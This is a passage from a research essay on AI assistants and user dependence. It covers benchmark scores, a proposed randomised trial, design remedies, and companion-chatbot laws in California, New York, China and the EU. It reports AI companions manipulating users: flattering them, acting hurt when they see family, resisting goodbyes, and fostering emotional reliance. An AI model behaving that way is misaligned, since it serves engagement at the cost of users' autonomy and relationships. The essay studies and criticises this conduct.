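For each behaviour, a model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 good and varied ones. Another model then marked each tested model's replies out of ten. In the test of important decisions, the imaginary user asks the tested model to decide something, such as whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for asking, such as stress. On average, Anthropic's models scored 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do.

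These models are more than a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Scores can also change quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on declining close relationships with users, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

People disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people marked some of the same replies, each person's marks agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The marking model agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. Some of the tests also rest on debatable assumptions. In the test about values, the imaginary user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and a model loses marks for steering them towards money. But on Westlund's account, a friend who asks why palindromes matter so much might help the user answer for their values, provided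 the friend accepts the answer.

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only the model's behaviour, which can indicate a risk to users but can't show whether a particular person has lost autonomy. If three women get advice from a model to leave their jobs, one may follow it, another may discover while arguing against it that she wants to stay, and the third may have resigned already. A model with excellent scores could still be bad for someone. If the nurse answers its thoughtful questions every night, she might eventually do all her thinking in those conversations and find it hard to think anywhere else. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating their scores as an objective measure of agency and call for randomised trials.

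### A year-long trial

A trial could separate useful reliance from lost autonomy if it compared different assistants and then took them away. Researchers would recruit adults who seldom use AI for personal matters, and randomly assign them to four groups for a year:

- The engagement group gets an assistant tuned for immediate approval and return visits.
- The task group gets the same underlying model, tuned to give accurate and direct help.
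- The questioning group gets the same model, tuned to help people reach important decisions themselves.
- The comparison group uses AI only for work.

Participants' pay wouldn't depend on how much they used the assistant. At the start, halfway through and at the end, everyone would do the unaided dilemmas and the test with bad advice, and answer questions about any attempts to cut down their use and the people they had consulted. The researchers would also ask how participants' real decisions had turned out. Then all four groups would spend a month without AI for personal matters and do the dilemmas again. The informed review would come last, so that it couldn't affect the other results, and a person rather than a chatbot would conduct it.

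The researchers should choose one main measure in advance, and the dilemmas after the month without AI would be the best choice. If they tested eight independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false positive even if the assistants had no effect.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

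people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1, about the size of the effect on loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks, would take 1,600 people per group. If a quarter dropped out, the researchers would have to start with over 2,100 per group, or about 8,500 in all. For a difference of 0.2, they would need a quarter as many.

| What the trial finds | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
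| The engagement group decides worse than the task group, even after a month without AI | Engagement optimisation reduced people's autonomy |
| The engagement and task groups both decide worse than the comparison group, by the same amount | Relying on a capable assistant reduced it, and engagement optimisation made no difference |
| The task group decides worse than the questioning group | Direct answers are part of the cause |
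| Groups with an assistant do worse at first but recover within the month | They were out of practice |
| The engagement group uses its assistant more and misses it more, but decides as well as everyone else | People became dependent without losing this part of their autonomy |

If reliance were useful, participants would make better real decisions during the year and do no worse on the unaided dilemmas at the end. If they made better decisions but did worse on the dilemmas, people would have to judge whether the trade was worth it.

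Some practical problems would remain. Many people in the comparison group would probably use AI anyway, which would make any effect look smaller. A year might also be too short, since the full loss in exam scores among Chinese students took about two years to emerge. It would also be wrong to give thousands of people the most manipulative assistant possible, so the researchers could limit themselves to methods that companies already use, and let anyone switch assistants at any time while still following them up.

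The last result in the table would count against the claim that engagement optimisation erodes autonomy through dependence, if the trial was precise enough to rule out a loss greater than about 0.1 standard deviations. The evidence against the claim would be especially strong if people in the engagement group also rejected bad advice as often as the others did, and still approved of their habit after seeing how the researchers had tuned the assistant.

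## When reliance supports self-direction and which protections help

Relying on an AI system can also give people more control over their lives. Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis can now turn up the heating and write to the council by voice, without waiting for her brother to visit. She depends on the software, since she couldn't manage as well without it, but she directs more of her life than before. A good protection against harmful dependence would not restrict her use of it.

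### What people gain from reliance

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites work on voice assistants as aids for people with multiple sclerosis, people with limited mobility, and autistic adolescents. These are probably the clearest gains, because the user often knows what she wants and the assistant only removes an obstacle. In Mackenzie's terms, she gains self-determination without giving up any self-governance.

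An assistant might also help someone whose partner controls her. If a husband handles all the money and tells his wife she wouldn't understand it, an assistant could explain the bank statements and help her work out whether she could afford to live alone. She would need to be able to delete those conversations, since he might read them.

The case for companions is weaker, because it rests mostly on what users say. Although Namvarpour and colleagues had searched for signs of dependence, they also found benefits in posts that seemed to come from teenagers, who used companions for comfort, to explore who they were and to rehearse difficult conversations. But a post can't show whether the rehearsal worked. A boy who practises telling his father he wants to quit football has gained something if he then tells him, but if he is still practising a year later, the companion may be helping him put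 it off.

Kirk and colleagues describe users who say that companions ease their loneliness, and cite research suggesting that feeling supported by one may help prevent suicide. The trials are less encouraging. In one, people who talked to a warm model were no less lonely after four weeks than people who talked to a cold one. But those people came from the general population, so we can infer little from the result about someone who is housebound and has nobody else to talk to.

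Even if an AI companion makes a lonely man better off, a different design might help him more. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* therefore compares having a companion both with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. A companion that eases his loneliness but acts hurt whenever he sees his sister may be better for him than none, yet it still harms him compared with the more responsible design. So the benefits of companions are a reason to keep them available, but they don't justify every feature.

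### Changing how assistants behave

Developers could train assistants on how people's decisions turn out, as well as on which reply they prefer now. For example, a company could ask consenting users, a month after a big decision, whether they stood by it and whether it felt like their own. It could then train a preference model to predict their answers and reward the assistant for replies that score well.

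This would be slow and noisy, because an answer given a month later also reflects everything else that happened that month. An assistant might also raise its score by making people content with whatever they had decided, which is the hypnotist problem again. The company would also need a measure that doesn't rise just because people are content, such as how well they handle an unfamiliar dilemma alone.

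There is better evidence for assistants that give less direct help. In the Turkish mathematics trial, students who got hints instead of solutions had no detectable deficit in the later exam. With personal decisions, an assistant could ask for the user's own view before giving advice, so that she can compare the two. But the Turkish trial didn't cover personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job, and the question would annoy someone who has already thought the matter over. In Cheng, Lam and colleagues' experiment, people chose less directive replies almost half the time, so they don't seem to mind them much. A sensible compromise would be to ask first only when a decision is important and hard to reverse.

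Letting people choose when they get help may not be enough. In the chess trial, players who could ask for help whenever they liked improved only about half as much as those who couldn't.

A less relationship-seeking default would target attachment, and users seem to lose little from it. In the four-week trial, people found the colder versions just as helpful, and the warm versions lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them. Most weekly users don't change their chatbot's tone, so a new default would reach most of them, and anyone who wanted a warmer assistant could still ask for one.

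### Notices and break reminders

Several laws require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but attached users mostly know this already. Kirk and colleagues quote Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, on how his secretary reacted to it. She had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. A Replika user quoted in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* acknowledges that the companion is a program, then worries about how it will cope alone if the user can no longer talk to it. A notice might help a small child or a confused person, but it wouldn't have told the secretary or the Replika user anything new.

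Reminders to take a break every three hours would reach few users. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people averaged only a few minutes of use a day. Even someone who spends over three hours a day with a companion, in twenty sessions of ten minutes, may never see a reminder that counts only continuous use. The nurse could hand over every important decision in half an hour a week without ever seeing one. A reminder is more likely to help someone who meant to stop at eleven and is still chatting at two in the morning.

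### Making it easier to leave

Kirk and colleagues argue that people see an AI system as a partner in a relationship partly because it seems irreplaceable and the conversations build on a shared past. Letting users take their history to another service would protect them from domination more than from dependence. The company would be easier to replace and would have less power over them, but they might be just as attached to the AI after the move.

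Users also need to be able to erase their history. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend giving users control over what a companion remembers, along with technical and emotional support for leaving. They cite research in which people struggled to keep the conversations they valued and to remove sensitive things they had shared.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests a gentler ending based on the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected pet died, but some well-kept pets grew up, found a partner and left. An AI companion could similarly leave its user with a happy ending, which might spare her the guilt of abandoning it. Many users would object to a companion programmed to leave, so it would be better to offer such an ending to people who have decided to stop. There is more evidence for giving users notice, which reduced people's sense of loss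 in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

### What the law requires

California has two laws on companion chatbots. The first, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it probably covers general assistants like ChatGPT. The law doesn't mention dependence, but it requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

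Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), Adam's Law replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with a much longer list from July 2027. By default, children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications, and only a parent will be able to change these settings. Unlike SB 243, the law also addresses attachment itself, by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, or encouraging them to rely on it for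 emotional support.

The law also requires memory between conversations to be off by default, with exceptions for those aged 16 and over. The evidence for this rule is weaker. Memory made little difference to most results in the four-week trial of warmer and colder models, though all the participants were adults.

New York's 2025 law protects users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

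Governor Kathy Hochul signed another law in October 2026 that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January. But *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), which covers an announcement by the attorney general who will enforce the law, says the new protections for children start in June 2027.

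China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence most directly. A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes these duties for providers:

- They must not pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships.
- They must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact or create dependence.
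- They must remind everyone about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and give a further warning to users who seem excessively dependent.
- They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation.
- They must let users copy and delete their chat records, and announce a closure in advance if they can.

The fourth duty would prohibit the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in five popular apps. But the scope of the rules is uncertain. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services such as work assistants that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. The nurse's assistant might start outside the rules and come within them as she confides in it more. The rules also forbid content that violates "socialist core values", so they increase the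 state's control over users while protecting them from the company's influence.

The EU's AI Act concentrates on manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Article 5 doesn't mention dependence, and an assistant that gave the nurse honest advice until she stopped deciding for herself would probably not violate it.

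| Law | Whom it protects | How it treats dependence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors | Doesn't mention it | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | Restricts encouragement of emotional reliance | Penalties of up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations; harmed children can sue |
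| New York, 2025 | Everyone | Doesn't mention it | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 | Under-18s | Bans a dozen "unsafe" features | The attorney general can seek damages, a shutdown or the destruction of data |
| China | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors and older people | Bans inducing it | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); authorities can order a service to stop |
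| EU, AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Covers it only if it involves banned manipulation or exploitation | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The size of the fines matters less than it seems. A large Chinese company could easily afford a 200,000 yuan fine, but an order to stop the service would be serious. Under Adam's Law, a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. New York's 2025 law gives individual users no right to sue, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, so enforcement depends on the attorney general having the time and will to act.

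American legislators are considering broader rules. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a Tennessee bill, passed by both houses, that would make it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. The bill would intervene at training, the first step in the process by which an assistant could erode autonomy. Virginia's senate passed a bill to curb emotional dependence among users of all ages, but the legislature has carried it over to 2027.

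### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Levy, they allege that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. If the states proved this, they would establish deception and injury, but not necessarily that users became less able to direct their own lives.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI bears more directly on companies' power over attached users. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a group of attorneys general has asked the court to impose safeguards on any sale, because a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings. Everything a user chose to tell a companion under one company's terms could end up in another company's hands.

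### Protecting adults from products they like

A 40-year-old man who spends four hours on a Sunday talking to an AI companion may enjoy it and harm nobody. It would be odd to limit him to two hours to protect his autonomy. Khader's warning about forcing better options on people applies to him, as does the ordinary liberal view that adults may waste their time if they choose.

Laws for children can affect him too. Under Adam's Law, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must treat them all as children, and can't relax the time limits for a user it doesn't actually know to be an adult. He would therefore have to give up some privacy to get his third hour. In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a business coalition objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that a children's law shouldn't create new duties towards adults.

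Protections for children also give parents power, which is usually reasonable but not always. A girl whose father controls her may need an assistant because he can't see what she asks it. Adam's Law partly allows for this. It lets chatbots give children information about abuse, and it doesn't require an operator to notify a parent of an imminent risk of self-harm if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

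For adults, most of the objection disappears if people choose their own limits. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* distinguishes first-order agency, which is acting on what you want now, from second-order agency, which is acting on what you want to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves only the first. If the nurse sets her assistant to refuse questions about her boyfriend after midnight, a refusal at one in the morning frustrates her but carries out her own decision.

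A company could let her tighten such a limit at once but make her wait a day to loosen it, with an exception for emergencies. A limit she can switch off with one tap will fail on the nights she needs it, but one she can't switch off at all could leave her without help when something serious has happened.

Limits that users set themselves don't help people who never set any, including contented users who have handed over a great deal to the assistant. For them, the default settings matter most, and the company has to choose those. A company that turns on warmth, memory and notifications by default has already chosen for its users, so a law requiring a plainer default takes little away from them, as long as they can easily change it.

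Rules about companies' conduct are easier to justify than rules about how long adults may use a product. Few people want an app that ignores their goodbyes, and banning that design leaves them free to chat for as long as they like. But some people enjoy writing stories with a jealous or needy character, so a ban should exempt characters that users knowingly ask for. After a regulator raised concerns about minors, Replika removed erotic roleplay for all adults, which was too broad a protection.

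Interventions aimed at particular dependent adults are harder to justify, because a company has to monitor private conversations to find them. Strong attachment also seems to be rare among users of general assistants, so a detector could well be wrong about most of the people it flags, as with emotional deference. On a companion app, where attachment is more common, a larger share of the flags would be correct.

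A mistaken call to a user's mother could do much more harm than a mistaken pop-up. China's rules require providers to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact only in serious cases, such as a threat to life or a major financial loss. Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says in the center's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that regulators will have to keep working out how to balance users' autonomy against necessary protection.
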